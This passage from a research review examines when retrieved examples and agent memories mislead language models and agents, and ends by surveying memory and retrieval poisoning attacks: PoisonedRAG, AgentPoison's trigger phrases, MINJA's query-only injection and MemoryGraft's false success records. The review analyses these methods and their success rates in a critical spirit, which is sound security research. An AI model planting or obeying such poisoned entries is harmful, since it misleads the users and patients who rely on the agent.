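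Another study suggests that length matters. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Ministral, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.5% with no example, 68.1% with random solved problems and only 26.5% with retrieved ones. The gap between random and retrieved examples may not be due to similarity alone, because the retrieved ones came from a different pool, which left out problems that the model always solved. The remaining problems were probably harder, with longer solutions, and the researchers also found that a long context can reduce the benefit of useful examples.

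On the same test, examples helped a small version of Gemma 4, which scored 67.7% with no examples, 77.9% with random examples and 74.1% with retrieved ones. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required format, so the examples may have helped by showing it the format rather than how to do the mathematics.

### Copying a step and missing an idea

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to two failures. In the first, the model treats the new problem as if it were the example and copies steps from the example. In one case, the example problem was to split the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its reasoning divided the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The new problem was about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model reused the idea of two groups and concluded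 that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

The conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues present this as a misapplied step. A number is divisible by 22 if it is even and divisible by 11. To be divisible by 11, the two sums of alternate digits must differ by a multiple of 11. The sums total 36, so their difference is even. It can't exceed 16, because four of these digits sum to at least 10 and at most 26. The only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so both sums are 18.

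The model mistakenly left out the other condition, that the last digit must be even. There are eight ways to choose the four digits for the odd positions so that they sum to 18. The digits in the odd positions can then go in any order, as can those in the even positions, which gives 8 × 24 × 24 = 4,608 numbers. Half of them end in an even digit, so the right count is 2,304. The model did borrow a step without deriving it, but that step was true and didn't cause the error.

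A chemistry case shows harmful copying more clearly. The example and the new question both included the instruction to "arrange the compounds in order". The example ranked compounds by a simple rule about how crowded their molecules are. For the new question, about substituted benzenes, the model produced a similarly simple two-way rule that ignored the halogens, a well-known exception.

In the second failure, the example contains a useful idea that the model misapplies. One example listed every pair of neighbours to rule out forbidden arrangements. In the new problem, eight people chose from a row of 16 chairs so that nobody sat next to two others. The same method would have worked if the model had listed the neighbouring chairs and ruled out any three occupied chairs in a row, but it ruled out any two in a row. That leaves 9 sets of chairs, whereas the right answer is 2,907.

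A model can fail to carry over a useful idea even when the search has found a true analogue. Wang and colleagues give cases of both failures but don't count how often either occurs, so we can't tell how much of the measured loss each one explains.

### Taking the example away before the answer

Their first remedy was to let the model reason with the example in view, then remove the example and have the model answer from the question and its own reasoning. This worked better than leaving the example in place, but not as well as giving no example.

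Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, adds a comparison:

1. The model compares the example question with the new one and notes what they share and where they differ.
2. Using this comparison and the example's solution, it writes down the strategies that should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem with those strategies, without seeing the example's reasoning.

The first two steps resemble the comparison exercise that helped the consultants. An extended version of the method then has the model check its reasoning for errors and revise it, up to three times.

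The table compares both versions against giving the model no example, and against a simpler use of extra computation in which the model solves the problem 3 or 32 times and gives its most frequent answer.

| Test and model | No example | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-Distill 7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| AIME, R1-Distill 14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
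| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| GPQA, R1-Distill 7B | 51.3% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| GPQA, R1-Distill 14B | 59.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0% | 40.3% | 42.4% | 40.1% | 41.9% |

Both versions scored higher than giving no example in every row, so the remedy turned a loss into a gain. GPT-4.1 also improved on AIME, from 34% to 48%. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and many of these gains amount to one or two problems.

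The gains also don't show that the retrieved example was useful. A vote over 32 answers uses no example, yet it did slightly better than the full method on AIME with all three models. Running the same steps with an unrelated example would show whether the retrieved one matters or the model just benefits from extra work on the question.

### Examples chosen by embeddings and by experts

Wen and colleagues compared retrieved examples with expert choices in MathNet-RAG, another part of MathNet. Experts paired each of its 35 olympiad problems with another real problem that a similar idea helps to solve. In the first problem of one pair, the solver must prove that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers, all greater than 1, can never equal a product of 4,028 such numbers. In the second, one person multiplies a billion consecutive numbers, another multiplies two million, and the solver must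 prove that their results differ.

Seven models attempted each problem with no example, with an example retrieved by an embedding model, and with an example chosen by the expert. Each example came with its official solution. Both people and language models graded all the answers.

| Model | People: no example | People: retrieved | People: expert | LLMs: no example | LLMs: retrieved | LLMs: expert |
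|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8% | 89.5% | 97.3% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1% | 92.9% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 75.2% | 86.6% | 87.1% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 73.1% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 55.5% | 52.4% | 46.0% | 50.3% | 56.4% |
| OLMo 3 Think | 45.2% | 54.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
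| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 24.1% | 19.6% | 30.0% |
| Average | 61.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 60.5% | 65.4% |

Under human grading, DeepSeek gained a little from the retrieved example and more from the expert's, as expected. Most of the other models didn't follow this pattern. Gemini and Grok, for example, scored slightly higher with the retrieved example than with the expert's.

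Human and LLM grades lead to different conclusions about whether retrieved examples help. Under human grading, five of the seven models did better with the retrieved example than with none, but under LLM grading, five did worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes returned near-misses that added noise. That is plausible given how often near-misses came first in their retrieval test, but it can't explain why the two kinds of grader scored the same answers so differently.

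With 35 problems, the standard errors run from 2.7 to 8.5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. DeepSeek's gain of 12.5 points from the expert's example is slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, though comparing the results problem by problem might be more precise. Average scores are higher with the expert's examples than with no example under both kinds of grading, by 5.4 and 3.2 points. This is the most consistent evidence in the data that a well-chosen example helps, but it is weak.

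### Right and deliberately bad examples

Rashid and Kellis compared good and bad examples more directly by testing DeepSeek-v4-flash on 210 MathNet problems under three conditions: with no example, with an equivalent problem and its solution, and with a problem that looked similar but was structurally unrelated. Its accuracy stayed between 67% and 70% in all three.

With no example, the model solved 146 problems and failed 64. With the right example, it solved 10 of the 64 it had failed but failed 13 of the 146 it had solved, a net loss of 3. With the bad example, it solved 8 of the 64 but failed 11 of the 146, also a net loss of 3.

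These rates can be turned into a break-even point. The right example repaired 10/64 = 15.6% of failures and broke 13/146 = 8.9% of successes. If a solver's unaided accuracy is p, the example helps when

(1 − p) × 15.6% > p × 8.9%

which holds when p is below about 64%. At these rates, an example would help a solver that fails often and harm one that usually succeeds. The same calculation for the bad example gives about 62%, so the threshold hardly depends on whether the example was any good.

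This similarity is a reason to distrust the threshold. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same prompt, so some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. Chance alone would produce about as many repairs as breaks, and equal numbers would put the calculated threshold at the solver's own accuracy, here 69.5%, regardless of how useful the example was. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 10 would occur about 68% of the time. The experiment didn't include a second run with no example, which would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

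The results also don't show that examples have no effect. The net loss of 3 problems is 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The right example could therefore have raised accuracy by about 3 points or lowered it by about 6 without the test detecting it.

There was also little room for an example to help, because most of the failures were unfinished answers. The model could write at most 32,768 tokens per problem, and about 31% of its answers reached that limit. With no example, 62 of its 64 failures were unfinished, and only two were finished but wrong. In that condition, it finished 146 answers, of which 144 were correct, and the graders also accepted two unfinished answers. On the 127 problems that the model finished under all three conditions, it was at least 97.6% accurate in each.

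So the test mainly measured whether the model finished before running out of space. The results suggest that a strong solver can ignore a bad example, at least on problems it already handles well. They provide little evidence about problems the model would get wrong even with unlimited space, where a good example would help most.

### The same error without a search

A model can be misled by a resemblance to something it memorized in training, even when no example has been retrieved. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 well-known riddles and altered versions, in effect near-misses, that had lost their trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

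Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every item ten times. The researchers also gave six items each to 100 people.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro declined much less than the others. In 90.8% of the errors on these riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

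To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is good evidence that memorisation misled the models, because a general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores.

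Looking for a trick can be reasonable when a question has the form of a riddle and ends with "How is this possible?" Fascendini and colleagues accept that a model could have learned this as a sound statistical rule. But people who saw the same wording usually noticed that the altered versions needed no trick. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so models that reason at length may do better.

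Models can also misjudge two cases when both are in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) gave 199 business students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4 two stories, followed by one of two business problems. One story was the tumour problem with its solution, which matched the problem of a factory that needs supplies when neither road nor rail alone can carry them all. In the other story, shipwrecked sailors believed that dolphins guide people to land, because the sailors whom dolphins had pushed out to sea never came back to tell anyone. This matched the problem of a training course that seemed to work in a trial because the dissatisfied participants had dropped out.

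Without a hint, GPT-4 never claimed to have used either story. The researchers then told it, as they told the students, that one of the stories could help. After that hint, GPT-4 claimed to have used the right story in all 30 runs, but also the wrong one in 29. The students were more selective, claiming the right story in 30 of 92 cases and the wrong one in 12.

When GPT-4 misapplied a story, it usually relied on a surface similarity. For the coastal factory, it took "inspiration" from the dolphins and proposed carrying goods with underwater drones. The students' mistakes more often involved a wrong idea of what caused what.

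With the hint, GPT-4 solved the problem in all 30 runs, compared with 21 of the 92 students, so citing the wrong story did not prevent it from finding the right solution. The hint may have encouraged GPT-4 to mention both stories, whether or not they had influenced its answer. These results come from a September 2024 version of GPT-4 and may not hold for current models.

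## What happens when an agent acts on the wrong memory?

A wrong answer does little harm if someone checks it before using it. But an agent acts as it goes, so if it follows a procedure from the wrong memory, it can delete a file or place an order before anyone notices, and some of these effects are impossible to undo. The agent may then save a record of what it did, which makes the mistake available as a memory for later tasks.

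*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the memory of an agent that managed a simulated email account. One entry is a procedure for deleting read emails unless they are both starred and marked as a priority. When the agent later counted unread emails with a certain label, this was the most similar procedure in its memory. The agent got the count right, but if it had copied the procedure, it would have deleted emails that the user only wanted counted.

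Acting also has an advantage, because the environment's response can reveal the mistake, though this only prevents harm if it happens before the damage is done. An agent that tries to open a missing drawer finds out at once, whereas a model that answers a factual question wrongly usually gets no such signal.

### Do agents copy what they retrieve?

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely three agents followed the cases they retrieved. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks from network traffic. For each new task, the agent received one to four similar past tasks and what it had done in each. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

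Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the new task was to the retrieved one, and how similar the agent's new output was to the old output. For the hospital agent, they compared tasks by the cosine similarity of the questions' embeddings, and outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. The more similar the tasks were, the more similar the outputs were, a pattern they call *experience-following*. They found it in all three agents and, for the driving agent, also with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

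This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Similar tasks usually need similar solutions, so an agent that ignored its memory could produce the same pattern. The graphs also plot running averages over all the tasks so far, and both averages may rise because a growing store contains closer matches. For the driving agent, the paper's appendix describes the output measure as a comparison with the correct path, not the retrieved one. If so, the measure tracks accuracy instead of imitation.

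Another experiment with the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers let the agent retrieve the same past tasks, but replaced the paths it had planned for them with the correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. Only the stored paths had changed, so they must have influenced the new ones.

### How errors spread through a store

An agent that saves every path it plans may use a poor path as the example for the next similar task, then save that result too. Xiong and colleagues call this *error propagation*. When the driving agent saved every path, or a language model decided which to save, the gap between its performance with its own records and with the corrected ones widened over time. The gap gradually closed when the agent saved only paths close to the correct one.

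The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four policies for adding records. All four started from the same store of 100 to 180 cases.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

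The hospital and driving agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. The strict check produced the best results for all three agents, but it used the correct answers as a stand-in for a human reviewer, and a working agent seldom has those answers. Approval by the language model is more realistic. It nearly doubled the hospital agent's success rate, but the driving agent did slightly worse with it than when it saved nothing. The network agent's scores are too close together to support much of a conclusion about the policies.

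Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One rule deleted any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times if the tasks it guided went badly on average. With the strict check, this rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for the hospital agent, from 50.9% to 51.8% for the driving agent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent. When the language model was the judge, the same rule lowered the driving agent's success from 37.0% to 34.0% and the network agent's from 60.7% to 53.1%. With an unreliable judge, the rule may delete good records as well as keep bad ones.

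A second rule removed records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 to 300 tasks. Combining the two rules under the strict check reduced the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 248 and still raised its success rate to 42.9%.

The hospital records that the first rule deleted resembled the new questions about as closely as the records it kept, but the agent's new code was much less similar to the code in the deleted records than to the code in the kept ones. Near-misses could produce this pattern, which also suggests that the agent wasn't copying the deleted records. Xiong and colleagues think the agent got little help from these records and had to rely on its own reasoning.

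### A procedure for the opposite goal

Zhu and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent with a built-in memory, on the "find-living" family of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science tasks. Hermes scored −100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while an agent without memory solved the task. They report that Hermes retrieved a concrete procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, followed it exactly and ended in a state that the benchmark penalises.

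Heating tin until it melts and cooling tin until it solidifies involve the same metal and probably many of the same steps, such as finding the tin and checking its temperature, so descriptions of the two tasks have similar embeddings. But an agent that copies the heating procedure when it should cool the tin will move away from its goal, even if it gets every shared step right.

The benchmark had only 23 tasks, so a few extreme scores could change its average a lot. If the agent without memory scored 100 on a task and Hermes scored −100, that task alone would put Hermes's average 200/23 = 8.7 points lower than the other agent's. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Hermes averaged 27.4 points less than the agent without memory, so one such task would account for about a third of the gap, and three would account for nearly all of it.

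The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Hermes is a complete agent and the study did not test it with its memory switched off. Hermes also did badly on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and any part of its design could be at fault. The table shows average scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The AppWorld column gives the share of tasks completed in the smaller of two test sets.

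| System | AppWorld | WebArena (websites) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 62.8 | 24.7 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| Flat list of task summaries | 66.4 | 30.7 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
| Hermes | 30.4 | 31.6 | 84.5 | 48.3 |
| Five other memory systems | 66.8–75.2 | 28.4–33.3 | 91.0–96.7 | 87.9–93.4 |

Six of the seven memory systems beat the agent without memory on every measure and with both models. One of the six simply searched a flat list of summaries by embedding, so a flat memory doesn't have to be harmful. The seventh, Hermes, still beat the agent without memory on ALFWorld, which includes both heating and cooling tasks. Some of the gains are uncertain, especially on ScienceWorld, where scores varied widely from run to run. Better evidence that opposites cause trouble comes from Zhu and colleagues' own system, STRATA, which scored higher when it warned the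 agent about procedures with opposite actions.

Other studies also find that memory usually improves average performance but that detailed records can make agents worse at some tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories only from other kinds of programming task. General insights raised average success on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%. Full trajectories raised the average to only 53.4% and lowered success on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, from 31.5% to 27.0%. In *Learning How to Remember* by Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026), raw trajectories raised a small model's success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 55.0% to 67.1% but lowered its ScienceWorld test score from 19.2 to 17.6.

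### Lessons that produce themselves again

Many agents store general lessons as well as trajectories, or instead of them. A lesson is shorter and easier to reuse, but a language model has to infer it from what happened and may infer the wrong thing. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a false lesson could outlast its own deletion:

1. The agent draws a false lesson from a task and stores it.
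2. It retrieves the lesson for a later task and acts on it.
3. It saves the new trajectory, including the actions that the lesson led to.
4. A language model reads this trajectory to find lessons and infers the same one again.

Suppose an agent happens to search the cabinets before heating an egg in the microwave, and concludes that it should always search the cabinets first. It will do so the next time and probably succeed, because the search only wastes steps. Even if someone deletes the lesson, the agent's memory now holds two successful trajectories that begin with the cabinets, and both support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

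Anti-Persistence, a proposed remedy, stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the system retrieves similar trajectories and either shows them to the agent directly or has a language model turn them into guidance. The guidance can be actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid, and the system chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks. It discards the guidance after the task, so it never reuses a faulty lesson directly, though errors can remain in the stored trajectories.

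Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks, then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. An agent that stored only trajectories succeeded on 53.5%, and one that stored only lessons on 49.0%. Storing both gave 49.3%, so adding lessons to trajectories made the agent worse on average. But all four agents with memory did better on average than an agent without it, which succeeded on only 40.6%, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise.

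A more direct test compared two versions of Anti-Persistence, one that discarded its guidance after each task and one that stored it for later. The table also includes the agent without memory for comparison.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
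| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four cases. For Llama-4-Scout, it removed nearly all the benefit of memory. Guidance written for one task may be true and still not suit the next, and it also takes up space in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the stored guidance was false.

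Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction by tracing each new lesson to the trajectories it was drawn from, and then to the stored lessons the agent had seen during those trajectories. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if it traced back to a flagged one. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

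Task difficulty could explain this pattern more simply. Lessons about a hard type of task will tend to earn flags, and the lessons that descend from them will often concern the same type of task. Wang and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't show cause and effect. Error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but this evidence doesn't establish how often it happens.

They also measured the immediate effect of false lessons on 30 AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons, each pair giving a correct and an incorrect rule on the same subject. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23.0% of the tasks with no lessons, 40.0% with the correct ones and 20.0% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no lessons, it completed about one fewer task with the incorrect lessons and about five more with the correct ones.

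Screening lessons before storing them had mixed results on WebShop. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, the success rate of an agent that stored only lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Unless the screening missed many errors, some of the harm from stored lessons must come from something other than errors.

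### Four causes of harm

A memory can make an agent worse for at least four reasons, which the flood example can illustrate:

- *A surface match to the wrong procedure.* The agent retrieves the drain case, which is true but describes a flood with a different cause.
- *A correct match that is outdated.* The agent retrieves a real levee plan for the same river, but the river has since changed course.
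- *A false lesson.* After one badly built levee failed, the agent concluded that levees never work.
- *Too much context.* The agent receives ten long flood reports, all of them accurate and relevant, and loses track of its task.

Better search might prevent the first problem, but it would do little about the others. A drop in performance after retrieval doesn't show which problem caused it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the second cause from the fourth in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*. They gave agents ten relevant, successful trajectories for each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, but some of the recorded commands were in a format that the simulation no longer used. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

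| What the agent retrieved | Average length in tokens | 14 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| The same, cut short | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full trajectories with updated commands | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Updating the commands changed only 19 of 877 lines but raised the smaller model's success from 20.1% to 82.1%. The updated trajectories were almost as long as the originals, so length can't have been the main problem. Shortening the originals helped the larger model more than the smaller one, but it also removed some of the old commands. Shortening the updated trajectories to about 1,500 tokens lowered success to 70.9% for the smaller model and 83.6% for the larger one, presumably because this also removed useful material.

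The fall from 72.4% to 20.1% happened because the agent was copying commands that no longer worked, even though the cases it retrieved were relevant. Without these controls, the fall could easily have been blamed on similarity search finding the wrong cases.

*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai et al., 2026) tested outdated memories by blocking an aisle in a simulated warehouse after an agent had received demonstrations of routes through it. Before the change, an agent that retrieved the part of a demonstration matching its current view succeeded on 66.0% of tasks, compared with 22.3% for an agent with no past experience. After the change, these rates fell to 37.0% and 10.0%. The outdated demonstrations still helped, probably because most of what they recorded was still true. Agents with written summaries succeeded less often than those with demonstrations, falling from 44.0% to 17.3%, and tried to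 enter the blocked area in 80.3% of tasks, compared with 64.7% for the agent with no past experience.

Newer models also act on wrong memories. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied agents that learned games without instructions and kept their knowledge in files. In one game, the direction of a control reversed between levels four and five and again before level six. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level five. One run corrected the stored value, then carried the correction into level six, where it was wrong. The other two runs changed their programs to require the direction at each level and found the right one within a few actions. The three runs still cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels, so feedback from the games kept the mistakes from doing lasting damage.

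*PACMI* (2026) notes that an outdated memory can match a new task as closely as it ever did, so a system cannot detect the problem by similarity alone. The language model often misses it too. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid, and found that models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question.

*MemDoctor* (2026) separates the effect of false content from that of distracting search results, although it tests question answering rather than action. Planting wrong values in a store of past dialogues raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. The increase was 68 points when no other evidence supported the right answer, but only 10 when other records or images did. Making the search return distracting results, without changing any stored record, left the failure rate at 8%. Among the agent studies,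 Xiong and colleagues' swap of stored driving paths and Wang and colleagues' paired lessons come closest to isolating the effect of false content.

The evidence on surface matches is weaker. Zhu and colleagues blame a surface match for the ScienceWorld failure, but didn't test whether Hermes would have succeeded with the right procedure. Tang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by replacing two of the four relevant demonstrations with ones from other tasks. Some replacements shared positions with the correct route but might then lead elsewhere, while others shared none. The search picked the overlapping replacements more often (66.9% against 45.5%), yet the agent succeeded no less often with them than with the others, perhaps because the shared part of the route still helped.

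A cleaner test would give the same agent one of two procedures of equal length, both up to date and correct for their original tasks. One would come from a task analogous to the new one, and the other from a near-miss. Rashid and Kellis's comparison of good and bad examples was similar, but their model only had to write answers to math problems.

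## Can an attacker exploit surface similarity?

An attacker can exploit surface similarity by *poisoning* a store, or placing harmful entries in it so that a system retrieves and follows them. Researchers have done this to RAG stores and agent memories in the laboratory, sometimes with a handful of entries. Whether the attack succeeds depends less on the size of the store than on how many legitimate entries match the same queries. In the most recent tests, agents that retrieved a poisoned entry usually didn't act on it.

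### Being retrieved and being followed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The search has to return the poisoned text for the attacker's target question, and the text then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. If the search returns poisoned text for 80% of the relevant tasks and the model follows it in 25% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 20% of all relevant tasks.

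Ranking by surface similarity makes the first condition easy to meet, because the score doesn't depend on whether the advice is right or who wrote it. In the flood example, an entry that described the town's flood in the town's own terms would score 1.00, whatever it recommended. The drain case got the same score by accident, but an attacker can write a near-miss like it deliberately.

Many agent memories make this even easier. They compare the new task only with the descriptions of old tasks, so the stored procedure, which does the harm, doesn't affect the ranking. The attacker has to anticipate what people will ask, but office and hospital tasks are often predictable.

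### Two attacks from 2024

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the store. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could neither read the store nor query the language model. In the harder version of their test, the attacker knew nothing about the search model either. Adding five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 legitimate texts still produced the false answer 97% of the time.

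That is about one poisoned text for every 540,000 clean ones, but most of the clean texts were unrelated to the question and would not have been retrieved anyway. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only if the poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the results. Five texts can easily outnumber the one or two passages that mention an obscure fact, but this would be harder for a fact that appears in hundreds of closely matching passages.

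How likely an attacker is to get write access depends on the store. If it is built from Wikipedia, the attacker could edit articles there, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents are open to malicious edits. Writing to a company's private store would probably require an insider.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents and assumed a more powerful attacker, who could add records to the agent's memory, knew the embedding model's parameters and could insert a chosen phrase into the user's instruction. The researchers chose this trigger phrase so that any query containing it would land in a region of the embedding space occupied only by the poisoned records. The agents handled queries without the trigger almost as well as before.

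The researchers used 20 poisoned records against a driving agent with 23,000 past experiences, 4 against a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages, and 2 against a hospital agent with 700 records. The hospital agent normally starts with four records. Nearly every attack they tried worked against a memory that small, so they enlarged it to 700 to make the test harder.

On average, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 81.2% of tests. The paper's abstract gives the attack's success rate as over 80%, and later papers repeat that figure, but the harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in only 62.6% of tests. Even 62.6% may overstate the attack's effect, because the main results don't include the rate of harmful outcomes without an attack, and some may be the agent's ordinary failures. In one version of the hospital test, for example, all the retrieved records were poisoned 96.7%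 of the time and the agent then took the intended action in only 7.7% of cases, yet the harmful outcome was recorded in 68.9% of tests.

### Poisoning through ordinary use

An ordinary user has no direct access to an agent's memory, but Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker may not need it. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory. The attacker only asks questions, worded so that the agent itself produces and saves faulty records. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves those records and repeats the fault. In one test, a hospital agent looked up the wrong patient's data.

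With GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's queries led to a faulty record, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries produced the faulty reasoning the attacker intended. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital data to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

Honest records made the attack less successful in some settings. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on that hospital data, but stayed above 80% on other hospital data and in the shop. They suggest that questions in the first data set are short and similar from patient to patient, so honest records about other patients also rank highly.

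In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a hospital agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack succeeded less than 7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and never against the Llama model.

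Success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker made four attempts. Six legitimate records and four poisoned ones make ten, so the search was probably returning the entire memory. The test also used only one pair of patients and ranked records by the number of differing characters instead of by embeddings, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

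The two studies suggest that genuine records protect a query only if they resemble it. A hundred records about other products did little to protect a shopper's query, while two about the right patient may have helped a great deal. If so, queries about rare subjects would be the easiest to attack.

### False records of past success

Agents that learn from experience tend to reuse what worked before, as the driving agent did with its stored paths. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted records of successes that never happened. They gave a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o a memory of 110 records, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, compared with the 9.1% expected from random selection.

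The search combined the best matches by shared words with the best matches by embedding, so a poisoned record only had to rank highly on one of the two lists. But Srivastava and He wrote the requests and supplied both the honest and the poisoned records, so they controlled what the poisoned records competed against. They also measured only retrieval. They report that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but not how often.

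The attack also assumes that the agent will run code it finds in a document. An attacker who can get code run this way could do damage immediately without poisoning the memory, although a poisoned memory would last longer. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes later attacks on the step in which an agent condenses its experiences into reusable skills. A skill based on a false record could outlast that record, as accidental errors can.

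### Results with current models

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval and imitation separately, using GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems. The agent worked through a chain of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, each in a new session. In the first session, the agent used a tool to read something that contained the attacker's text, such as an email. The attacker did nothing further and had no direct access to the memory.

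The researchers also tested an attacker who adapts by having a language model repeatedly revise the text for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs. The table shows the percentage of later tasks in which the agent retrieved some of the attacker's content, and the percentage in which it did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | What it stores | Standard text: retrieved | Standard text: followed | Adapted text: retrieved | Adapted text: followed |
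|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 89.8 | 21.0 | 93.4 | 44.0 |
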